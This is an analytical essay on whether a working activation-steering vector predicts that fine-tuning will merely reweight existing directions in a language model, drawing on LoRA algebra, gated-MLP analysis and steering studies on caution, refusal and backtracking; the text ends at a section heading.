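# Does successful activation steering predict that fine-tuning will only reweight existing directions?

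## What the steering forecast claims

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of what developers want. Either method can make a model more cautious or more inclined to refuse requests, which raises the question of whether both work through the same internal mechanism. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From Weights to Activations*, an overview of both methods, that the relation between them was still unclear. One possible answer is the steering forecast. Under this forecast, if adding a vector already produces a behavior, fine-tuning for that behavior should only amplify what is already there, because the model presumably contains most of what the behavior needs.

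In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) changed how cautious Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Google, was about money. They had the model choose 3,000 times between gambles paying $0, $50 or $100, used the choices to estimate which gambles it preferred, and fitted a vector in its activations that tracked those preferences. Adding the vector made the model more willing to gamble on choices such as a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

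Suppose a team sees this result and plans to fine-tune the same model for caution. The steering forecast is that the tuned model will be cautious because training has pushed its activations along the same line as the team's vector did, and that the rest of the network will respond to this push as it would have before fine-tuning. This is a prediction about mechanism. The team can also predict that the tuned model will take the sure $3,000, but that is a prediction about behavior, and the training data nearly guarantee it.

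Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ran an experiment close to the team's plan on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned it to pick the safe option in synthetic scenarios and examined what the training had added to the activations at one layer. Across 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, nearly all the additions lay along a single line. When they compared the average addition with the model's vocabulary, the ten closest tokens included "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". These results are roughly what one would expect from the forecast, though how much of it they confirm depends on its exact claim.

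### Vectors, directions and weight updates

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector h at each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer reads it and adds the output of its attention heads, which move information between positions, and the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes to it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Steering can work because later layers read the whole sum, including any vector an experimenter has added.

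A direction is a unit vector v in the same space as h, and the dot product v·h measures how much of h lies along it. Many interpretability researchers think that models represent properties such as sentiment or truthfulness along such directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues rely on it only as an approximation and warn that it may fail for some concepts, layers or models. The forecast needs the hypothesis to hold at least approximately, because if no direction in the model represents anything like caution, for example, fine-tuning has no existing direction for it to reweight.

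The standard way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on examples with the behavior and examples without it, average the activations in each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed a vector for every layer at several token positions, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Dividing that vector by its length gives v. Researchers can also train a steering vector by gradient descent on a loss, without contrasting examples.

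With v in hand there are two basic operations. Steering by addition changes the activations by

h → h + αv,

where the number α sets the dose and the sign. Zhu and colleagues scaled their vectors to unit length and let α run from −900 to +900. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h → h − v(v·h).

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction's component at every layer and token position, so that no layer could write it back. Removing a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behavior, meaning that the behavior stops without it. Steering by addition tests only whether the direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it induces the behavior.

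Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every weight matrix. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes a pretrained matrix W with d rows and k columns and learns an addition to it:

W → W + BA.

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. At rank 1, fine-tuning starts to resemble steering because the update changes the matrix's output along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

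Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, sits between the two. *ReFT* (2024) introduced it as a family of methods that freeze the weights, as steering does, and learn an edit to the activations by gradient descent, as fine-tuning does. The main version is

h → h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh),

where M, b and R are learned and R has a few orthonormal rows. The rows of R pick out a small subspace. Inside it the edit overwrites h with a learned function of h, and outside it h stays as it was. A steering vector with a fixed dose adds the same thing on every input, while a ReFT edit can vary with the input.

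### Reweighting, repurposing, replacement

Suppose the team has a direction v that steers caution and has fine-tuned the model. Training could have produced the cautious behavior in at least three ways.

*Reweighting* means that fine-tuning changes when or how strongly existing directions are active, while later layers use them as before. For example, the tuned model's activations might have a larger component along v whenever a question involves a gamble. Hu and colleagues suggested something similar in 2021. In the one layer of GPT-3 they examined, the rank-4 LoRA update amplified certain directions by a factor of about 21.5. The pretrained matrix already contained these directions but did not emphasize them.

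*Repurposing* means that fine-tuning keeps an existing direction but changes what later layers do with it. For example, a direction that represented mentions of danger before fine-tuning might afterwards make the model choose the safer option.

*Replacement* means that fine-tuning produces the behavior through directions or components that did not contribute to it before. In that case, v may still exist in the tuned model and still steer it, but the caution that training added depends on other directions or components.

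Real cases don't fit the definitions neatly. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, a base model (one with no instruction tuning or other post-training), keeps track of which box holds which object. They found 72 attention heads that reproduced the base model's accuracy of 66% on their own. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, and the same 72 heads, taken alone in those versions, reached 72% and 73%. The old heads still accounted for most of the accuracy, which fits reweighting. But when the researchers searched the two tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the old set plus about a hundred more. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a similar mixture for a grammatical task, where fine-tuning strengthened existing components and also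 produced new ones that copied what the old ones did. The steering forecast is about directions, so a new head that writes along an old direction, which later layers then read as before, should count as reweighting, even though someone counting heads would call it replacement.

The best example of repurposing is in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They studied backtracking, where a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another, often with the word "Wait". They computed one vector from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and another from those of a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while two random directions in a space of that size would typically score below 0.02. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model induced backtracking, but neither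 vector induced it in the base model. So fine-tuning added a response to a direction the base model already had. They also found that backtracking and the direction could each occur without the other, so the direction can be only one part of the mechanism.

The nearest case of replacement is in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), which covers five mathematical tasks that pretrained models did badly at. New circuits appeared after fine-tuning, but the connections between components changed more than the components did, so some of the change may be a rearrangement of existing components. The paper also argues that Prakash and colleagues' conclusion may not carry over to tasks where the model starts out weak. But a behavior that one added vector can induce is presumably one the model was already close to, so successful steering might identify just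 those cases where fine-tuning has little to build.

Distinguishing reweighting, repurposing and replacement takes several measurements. The simplest is to run the same prompts through the model before and after tuning, subtract the activations, and take the cosine between that shift and v. A shift mostly along v suggests reweighting or repurposing. A shift mostly in other directions suggests replacement, although repurposing can also produce one, because the important change may be in how later layers use v. To separate reweighting from repurposing, one can add the same amount of v to both models and compare their responses, as Ward and colleagues did. If the tuned model stays cautious after v is ablated, something other than v must be able to produce that caution. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed truthfulness and refusal directions separately in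 a base model and its post-trained version, compared them, and tried each model's directions in the other. The truthfulness directions were nearly the same and worked well in both models. The refusal directions differed, and the tuned model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's worked poorly in the tuned model.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Fine-tuning will only reweight" packs together claims that need different evidence:

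1. Fine-tuning can reach the behavior by a low-rank change.
2. Fine-tuning moves activations along the steering direction.
3. Later layers use that direction as they did before.

Claim 1 has good support for simple behaviors. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to make risky choices and then asked it about its own attitude to risk. A rank-1 LoRA on one matrix in one layer brought its answers into line with the training every time, and so did a single steering vector extracted from that LoRA. On a harder task, a game in which the model must get its partner to say a target word, the rank-1 LoRA scored 0.56 for one of the words, compared with 0.68 for a rank-32 LoRA on all layers. Hu and colleagues also did not expect low rank to suffice for every task, and gave the example of a task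 in a language absent from pretraining. A successful steering test does not prove claim 1 for weight updates in general, because steering and fine-tuning can express different functions even though they agree to first order, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows.

In any case claim 1 is weak. A rank-1 update can write along any direction whatever, including one at right angles to v.

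Claim 2 is the first part of the forecast that could easily be wrong. Wang and colleagues proposed, as a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the model already represents the relevant concept and that both LoRA and trained steering vectors find that representation. Some of their results fit this poorly. In a task where the model had to work out which mathematical function a codename stood for, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious difference vector, and runs with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions. If many directions can induce the same behavior, finding one does not show which one training will use. The caution case could provide a direct test, because Zhu and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues worked on the same model. But Zhu and colleagues' fitted vector steered choices best at layer 39, while Bozoukov and colleagues'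 LoRA did best at layer 19, and Bozoukov and colleagues did not compare their direction with the earlier one.

Claim 3 distinguishes reweighting from repurposing, but some of the cleanest experiments cannot test it. When researchers train a LoRA in a single layer, they freeze the weights of all later layers. Training therefore cannot change how those layers read a direction, and claim 3 is true by construction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers together, so the single-layer result may not apply to it.

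### Four outcomes, and what counts as a baseline

Steering either works or fails in the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning then either only reweights existing directions or does something more. The forecast applies to the cases where steering works, shown in the first row of the table.

| | Fine-tuning only reweights | Fine-tuning repurposes or replaces |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering works** | The forecast is right. Truthfulness in Du and colleagues' comparison looks like this. | The forecast is wrong. Refusal in the same comparison comes closest, though the vector that worked in the base model came from the tuned one. |
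| **Steering fails** | The test misses a case of reweighting, perhaps because the vector was a poor one. | The test rightly gives no reason to expect reweighting. Backtracking in Ward and colleagues' study belongs here. |

The lower left cell deserves attention because a failed steering test may reflect the behavior, or only how the vector was built. Zhu and colleagues also built a quicker vector by contrasting words about risk with words about safety, and it had little effect on the model's choices. A team that had tried only this vector would have recorded a failure, even though the fitted vector worked well on the same model. How well steering works also varies greatly between behaviors. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

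The second row also matters for judging the first, because successful steering is evidence of reweighting only if reweighting is more common where steering works than where it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers examine 100 behaviors and find that fine-tuning only reweights existing directions in 80 of them. Steering works for 50 of the 100, and 40 of those 50 are cases of reweighting. The forecast is then right 80% of the time, but always answering "reweighting" without testing steering would also be right 80% of the time.

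That constant guess is a baseline, a simple predictor that a more elaborate forecast must beat to justify the extra work. It is a strong one, because researchers have often found that fine-tuned models reuse mechanisms they already had. The steering test can in turn be the baseline for more laborious methods, such as mapping the model's circuits before training or fine-tuning a small pilot model and examining its internals. In its simplest form, the test needs two sets of prompts, a subtraction and some runs of the model, with no training. If weeks of circuit analysis predict the inside of the tuned model no better than the steering test does, the team planning its cautious model can skip that analysis.

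## When a weight update and an added vector do the same thing

If adding a vector and changing the weights were the same operation, we could safely predict from successful steering that fine-tuning will only reweight existing directions. The two are nearly the same in the simplest case, where the algebra is short. The algebra gets harder when training changes several matrices inside a nonlinear network.

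### A rank-1 update is a steering vector with a variable dose

At rank 1, LoRA's matrix B is a single column b and its matrix A is a single row a. If x is the vector that enters the pretrained matrix W, the updated matrix outputs

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x).

When W writes to the residual stream, as the last matrix of an MLP does, the extra part b(a·x) steers by adding the vector b, scaled by a·x instead of a fixed dose α. A rank-r update adds the sum of r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as conditional steering, in which the rows of A detect something in the input and the columns of B are the directions to add in response.

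Suppose a rank-1 update has made the team's model cautious, and a·x is 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 on three tokens. The update adds almost exactly 2b at each token, so the team could replace it with a steering vector without noticing much difference. Now suppose a·x is 0, 0 and 6, and only the last token mentions a bet. This update pushes the model toward caution only when a bet comes up. The mean of a·x is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who subtracts the activations before tuning from those after it, and averages over tokens, gets 2b both times and cannot tell the two updates apart. Cosines don't help because they ignore length, so the nearly parallel additions that Wang and colleagues found in their LoRA adapters are consistent with either case. The spread of a·x does distinguish them, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the constant push and 2.8 for the conditional one.

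Both updates count as reweighting if b lies along the steering direction and later layers read it as before. But a steering experiment tests only b. The experimenter chooses where to add the vector, whereas fine-tuning has to learn a, and successful steering does not show that the model computes anything a could use to recognize a bet. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) addresses the same limitation in trained steering vectors. Such a vector is added identically to every token, which may explain part of the gap between training only these vectors and training the full model. The paper proposes a rank-4 LoRA on the last matrix of every MLP, so that the addition can differ from token to token.

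Directional ablation fits the same formula exactly. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that removing the component along v from the output of a matrix W is the same as replacing W with W − vvᵀW. This is a rank-1 update with b = −v and a = Wᵀv, so the dose always cancels the existing component. Flipping the sign of the update amplifies that component instead. Amplification only reweights what is already there and cannot induce a feature that is absent from the activations, whereas adding a vector can. Steering by addition may therefore succeed on inputs where fine-tuning would have nothing to amplify.

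### Inside a gated MLP

Fine-tuning usually changes matrices in the middle of a nonlinear computation. Adila and colleagues worked out the comparison for the gated MLP, the kind in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It computes a vector of hidden features m from its input h and then outputs W_d m:

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor φ(W_g h) acts as a gate, so where it is near zero, the feature stays off regardless of W_u h.

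Now make a small change and keep only the terms proportional to it, which is what "first-order" means. Steering the MLP's input by Δh changes its output by about

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)].

Fine-tuning the three matrices changes the output by about

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)].

The brackets have the same form, with ΔW_g h in fine-tuning where steering has W_g Δh, and likewise for W_u. Steering has no counterpart to the term (ΔW_d)m, through which fine-tuning can change what a hidden feature writes to the residual stream. Steering the input can only change how active each feature is. The shared form doesn't make the brackets equal, because a single Δh would have to reproduce the effect of changing both W_g and W_u, and the Δh that does so will generally vary with h.

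Where the vector is added matters because of the extra term. A vector added just after the MLP can include (ΔW_d)m directly, but the layer's output also contains the attention heads' output and what was already in the residual stream. Adila and colleagues tested a small Llama model on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, and found that the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's whole output. They therefore moved the edit to the end of the block, after the MLP's output has been added to the stream.

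At that point, subtracting the original model's activation from the tuned model's always gives a perfect edit, which Adila and colleagues call the oracle. Every kind of training produces such a difference, even training that replaces the old mechanism entirely, so the oracle's existence is no evidence that fine-tuning will only reweight existing directions. The relevant evidence is how simple a function of h can approximate the oracle.

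A fairly simple edit to a model's activations can come close to full fine-tuning. Researchers trained rank-8 linear edits after every block of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six benchmarks. The edits used trainable parameters equal to at most 0.04% of the model, and their average accuracy came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on each model. LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below full fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.8 above it on Qwen 3 4B. Steering with an added vector is closer to another version of the edit, which learned a single constant vector per layer. That version averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Its worst result was on ListOps, where the model evaluates nested lists of operations. Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% there, against 77.1% with full fine-tuning.

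Constant vectors can get surprisingly close to what fine-tuning achieves, at least on some tasks. But I would not infer much about mechanism from this.

Two models can get the same score in different ways. Also, gradient descent found these vectors for each task at every layer, whereas a typical steering test uses one difference-in-means vector at one layer.

Some functions can be produced by only one of the two methods. Proposition 4.1 in the same paper covers a layer that outputs x + W F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's hidden features and stays fixed. Fine-tuning W changes how the layer uses F(x) but cannot change the x term. Steering after the block, which here may be any linear map, acts on the sum, so it applies the same map to both terms.

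The paper's two-dimensional example puts x and F(x) on the same axis, with F(x) = max(x, 0), so that the layer outputs (x + F(x), 0). The two methods can then reach these outputs:

- Fine-tuning: (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x))
- Steering: (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x)))

Suppose the second coordinate should be 0 when x is −1, and 1 when x is 1. Fine-tuning can produce these values with α₂ = 1. Steering cannot, because x + F(x) is −1 at the first point, so getting 0 there requires β₂ = 0, which also gives 0 at the second point. If the targets are −1 and 2 instead, steering can produce them with β₂ = 1, but fine-tuning cannot, because F(−1) is 0. In a real model, x and F(x) rarely share exactly the same directions, so a steering map could separate them, though it might need very large coefficients.

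Suppose the second axis is the caution direction. The fine-tuned layer writes to it only when one particular feature is active, and later layers read it as before. This is reweighting, but no linear edit at that point in the network reproduces it. So the forecast of reweighting may be correct even for an update that steering cannot imitate.

### Whether both start out in the same directions

Since the two methods can express different functions, Adila and colleagues tried training them together, with LoRA on the weights and an adapter on the activations. Naive joint training barely beat either method alone, because LoRA and the adapter had learned much the same thing.

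Their explanation is based on the gradients early in training, in the simplified layer above. Let R be the error (the target output minus the current one), Y the layer's outputs, and F its hidden features, all collected over the training examples. At first, the activation edit grows in proportion to RYᵀ and the weight edit in proportion to RFᵀ. R is the left factor in both products, so both edits can change the output only in directions where it is still wrong. If the leading directions of the two products coincide, the edits learn the same subspace. They need not coincide, but in a Llama model training on Winogrande, the top 50 directions matched closely at the three layers examined.

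This is the closest the theory comes to supporting claim 2, that fine-tuning moves activations along the steering direction. Given the same data and loss, a weight update and a trained activation edit initially move activations in the same direction. A difference in means, however, uses no loss or error signal, so the argument does not cover it. Directions outside the shared subspace were also useful. When Adila and colleagues forced the activation edit to stay at right angles to LoRA's output directions, accuracy improved on seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 22.8% to 24.4%. This fits with other evidence that many different vectors can steer the same behavior.

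Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, compared the effect of a weight change with a difference-in-means vector. A small weight change shifts the activations at every layer, and averaging that shift over examples gives a candidate steering vector, which they call the weight change's shadow. They took a single gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared its shadow with the mean difference in activations between true and false statements. The cosine similarity was about 0.58, peaking in late layers, and adding the shadow to the activations had a similar steering effect. This similarity is far above chance, but it means that only about a third of the shadow's squared length lies along the mean difference. They describe the result as preliminary, and it varied across layers.

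A direction measured at the start of training may not stay the right one. In the same paper, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko overtrained small models on one task until performance on another degraded, briefly retrained them to recover it, and examined which directions in weight space made up the recovery. The useful subspace drifted substantially within 100 steps, but in the LoRA experiments the first few recovery steps spanned a subspace containing 77% of the total movement. If activations behave similarly, a short pilot run would predict the rest of training better than a direction measured beforehand.

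### One step of preference learning

Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved that one step of gradient descent on a preference loss, with learning rate η, is equivalent to steering with coefficient η. This seems to be the result the forecast needs.

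The proof starts from how a language model scores its next token. It takes the dot product of the final activation r with an output vector u for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. When one compares two tokens, the normalizing constant cancels:

log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = r·(u⁺ − u⁻).

The gradient of this gap with respect to r is u⁺ − u⁻. For an earlier layer, the chain rule propagates that difference back through the layers in between. Averaging the gradient over the training pairs and moving the activations by η times the result adds a fixed vector to them. If the preferred token is always "safe" and the other is always "gamble", the vector at the final layer points from "gamble" to "safe".

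Much of this depends on the proof's assumptions. The proof applies the gradient step to the activations, whereas training applies it to the weights, and the effect of a weight change depends on the input. The proof also averages over the data before taking the step, which necessarily reduces many vectors to one.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) challenge the averaging step. The identity holds for one pair of tokens, so it does not imply a common direction when the pair changes from example to example. For answers longer than one token, it holds exactly only at the position where the two answers first diverge. Suppose the caution data were changed so that the safe option is labeled A in half the questions and B in the other half. At the final layer, the differences u_A − u_B and u_B − u_A average to zero, so the one-step steering vector is zero, even though a model could easily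 learn the task. A useful common direction would have to come from an earlier layer, where the model represents the option's safety rather than its letter. The proposition does not establish whether such a direction exists, so this has to be tested on the model.

Wolf and colleagues did not extend the result to a whole training run. They point out that fine-tuning makes many small changes on several behaviors that add up to a large one, while steering makes one large change in one direction.

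### One formula for three methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, gather weight updates, LoRA and steering into one expression. A linear layer that computes Wh + c, where c is a bias (a constant it adds on every input), becomes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (c + m₂Δc).

Fine-tuning the layer changes both W and c, LoRA adds a low-rank update to W, and a steering vector changes only c. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likewise compares steering vectors to BitFit, which fine-tunes only bias vectors. A steering vector added at a fixed strength is therefore a very restricted weight update.

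Xu and colleagues then trained all three kinds of change in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and scaled each by a multiplier. They measured preference, which is how much the model favored an answer with the target trait over a matched answer without it, and utility, which is how likely it was to give either answer rather than something off-topic or incoherent. The curves had much the same shape for all three methods. Preference rose linearly at small multipliers and then leveled off, while utility peaked near zero and fell on both sides. They propose that a large push moves activations outside the region that training has prepared later layers to handle. Curves based on this idea mostly fit the data with an R² above 0.95, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

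Similar curves also don't imply shared directions. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, where unmodified Gemma scored 50%, ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix reached 100%, a trained steering vector 97%, and the difference in means 53%. The trained vector and the difference in means have the same form in the unified formula, so the formula cannot explain why their scores differ so much.

### Where the equivalence fails

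A constant vector may reproduce only part of a weight update's effect. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs that made three models answer in elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They turned each LoRA into a steering vector by computing how fast the activations begin to change as the LoRA is scaled up from zero, averaged over prompts. Across single styles and combinations, the LoRAs produced the intended style 78.2% of the time and the vectors 42.6%. A merging method designed to keep the approximation error small raised the vectors' score to 46.4%. Part of the gap arose because the vectors acted at one layer and the LoRAs at all of them. The drop also varied widely by style, from 94.3% to 63.5% for bullet points and from 74.2% to 20.2% for analogies. Perhaps much the same change in activations can produce bullet points for any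 question, while a good analogy depends on what the question is about.

Adila and colleagues identify two sources of error in their bounds. One is curvature, because an update's effect may bend as the update grows, while a first-order approximation follows only the initial slope. Suppose a hidden feature has the gate φ(z) = max(z, 0), with W_g h = 0.5 and W_u h = 2, so the feature's value, φ(W_g h) · W_u h, is 1. Lowering the gate's input by 0.2 gives 0.6, which matches the first-order formula. If the input is lowered by 1, the formula gives −1, but the gate closes and the actual value is 0. They therefore limit their equivalence to small changes.

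The other source is variation between inputs, which averaging removes. Gates produce a lot of this variation, because a change to W_u has no effect on a feature whose gate is shut. The same update may therefore have a large effect on one prompt and none on the next, while a constant vector added after the MLP is applied to both. Jafari and colleagues derive a similar dependence for attention. LoRA on the query and key matrices changes the attention score between two tokens by an amount that depends on both, so what the update adds at one token depends on the rest of the text.

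The equivalence also fails when fine-tuning changes the MLP's features themselves, which Proposition 4.1 held fixed. This is the failure that matters most for claim 3, that later layers use the direction as they did before. Suppose a later layer's gate matrix has changed from W_g to W_g + ΔW_g, and the team adds αv to its input. The gate's input then moves by

αW_g v + αΔW_g v.

The first term, W_g v, is the layer's response to v before fine-tuning, and the second, ΔW_g v, is the change in that response, which is repurposing. The second term is the product of a change in the weights and a change in the activations. A first-order analysis discards all such products, so it cannot distinguish reweighting from repurposing. Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector worked only after fine-tuning, as one would expect if W_g v were negligible for that behavior and ΔW_g v were not.

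## What a successful steering test establishes

Zhu and colleagues' vector was enough to make Gemma gamble more, but this does not show that Gemma relies on the same direction when it chooses between gambles without steering. The forecast depends on Gemma doing so, because fine-tuning can only reweight a direction that already affects those choices.

### Many vectors can pass the same test

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that many different vectors fit the observations equally well. For example, suppose v steers well and the later layers ignore some other vector n. Then v + n and v + 2n steer exactly as well as v.

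Their theorem concerns the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. For a small dose α,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv,

where J, the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation h. Any n with Jn = 0 drops out. If one such n exists, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v.

Such an n may not exist. J has a row for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens and only a few thousand columns, so Jn need not be zero for any nonzero n. J also changes with the prompt, and Jn would have to be zero on every prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions from how activations vary. Across 200 prompts, Llama's activations spread over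 only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But this doesn't show that the other directions are inert, because later layers might still respond to a push along them.

The experiments support a looser claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector, v, for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random unit vectors at right angles to v and used classifiers to score the resulting text on 100 held-out prompts. They compared scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. With 50, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. In another test, some values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached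 about 0.7, which makes it hard to call the scores equivalent.

The logits changed much more than the trait scores. Adding a random vector as long as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had. The later layers were responding to these random vectors, but mostly in ways that had little to do with the trait. So the vectors were roughly interchangeable for steering a trait such as politeness, but not for the model's output as a whole.

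Vectors from different procedures can also look interchangeable. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath took a second vector along the line where activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d between the two stayed below 0.27. Because d compares the vectors with each other and not with the unsteered model, they would also look equivalent if neither did much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, avoids this problem. Its seven vectors, built from different types of prompt, pointed in substantially different directions, but the sizes of their effects were highly correlated, which would not happen if the vectors did nothing.

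Parts of a vector that have no effect on the model's behavior complicate any comparison between v and the change that fine-tuning makes. Suppose two vectors share an effective part of length 1, and each also has its own inert part of length 2, with all three parts at right angles. The two vectors steer identically, but their cosine similarity is 0.2. A low cosine similarity between v and the fine-tuning shift is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning replaced the existing direction rather than reweighting it.

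### A route the model does not normally use

A vector can also work through a part of the network that plays no role in the behavior otherwise. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens in activation patching, where researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons that outputs whatever number x it receives:

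| Neuron | Activation on input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

The output depends on x only through h₃. It ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant, so it could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and replace the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on x = 5. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, matching the output for x = 5 even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch works because the difference in h₁ between the two runs makes h₂ nonzero, which no input does.

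Steering by addition makes this even easier, because the experimenter can add 2 to h₂ and raise the output by 4. Whether a steering vector changes h₂ depends on how the experimenter finds it. The difference in means between runs on 5 and runs on 1 is (4, 0, 4). Half of its squared length lies on h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and none lies on h₂, which never differs between the runs. A vector trained to raise the output moves along (0, 2, 1), the direction in which the output rises fastest. Four-fifths of its squared length lies on h₂, the dormant neuron. At equal length, it changes the output about three times as much as the difference in means does. The trained vector is better for steering, but we learn less from it about how the network works.

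Fine-tuning can also use the dormant neuron, h₂. Suppose gradient descent trains all the weights to output 2x instead of x. The first step moves the hidden activations along (0, 2, 1), the same direction as the trained vector. This strengthens h₃ (reweighting) and switches on h₂ (replacement). The step also changes the output weights along (1, 0, 1), so the output begins to depend on h₁ (repurposing). A trained vector may therefore predict well where fine-tuning will move the activations, even when fine-tuning does more than reweight existing directions.

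Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply "Mary" in sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The researchers trained a direction inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference for the right name. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

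A direction trained in the residual stream kept much more of its effect after a similar removal. It reduced the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after, while patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through the stream. This is somewhat reassuring, since most steering is done there.

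In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. They applied the removal test to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. But because h₃ is not at right angles to everything the output weights ignore, the patch gives only 1.8 after the removal, so the test would reject the correct answer. They also note that the GPT-2 direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They regard an effect that survives scrutiny as a fact about the network's representations.

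The objection to the removal test seems right, but whether "illusion" is the right word matters little for forecasting. Both sides agree that h₂ stays at zero on every ordinary input, so when a vector works through h₂, there is no existing activity there that fine-tuning could simply amplify.

### Training inflates what a direction can do

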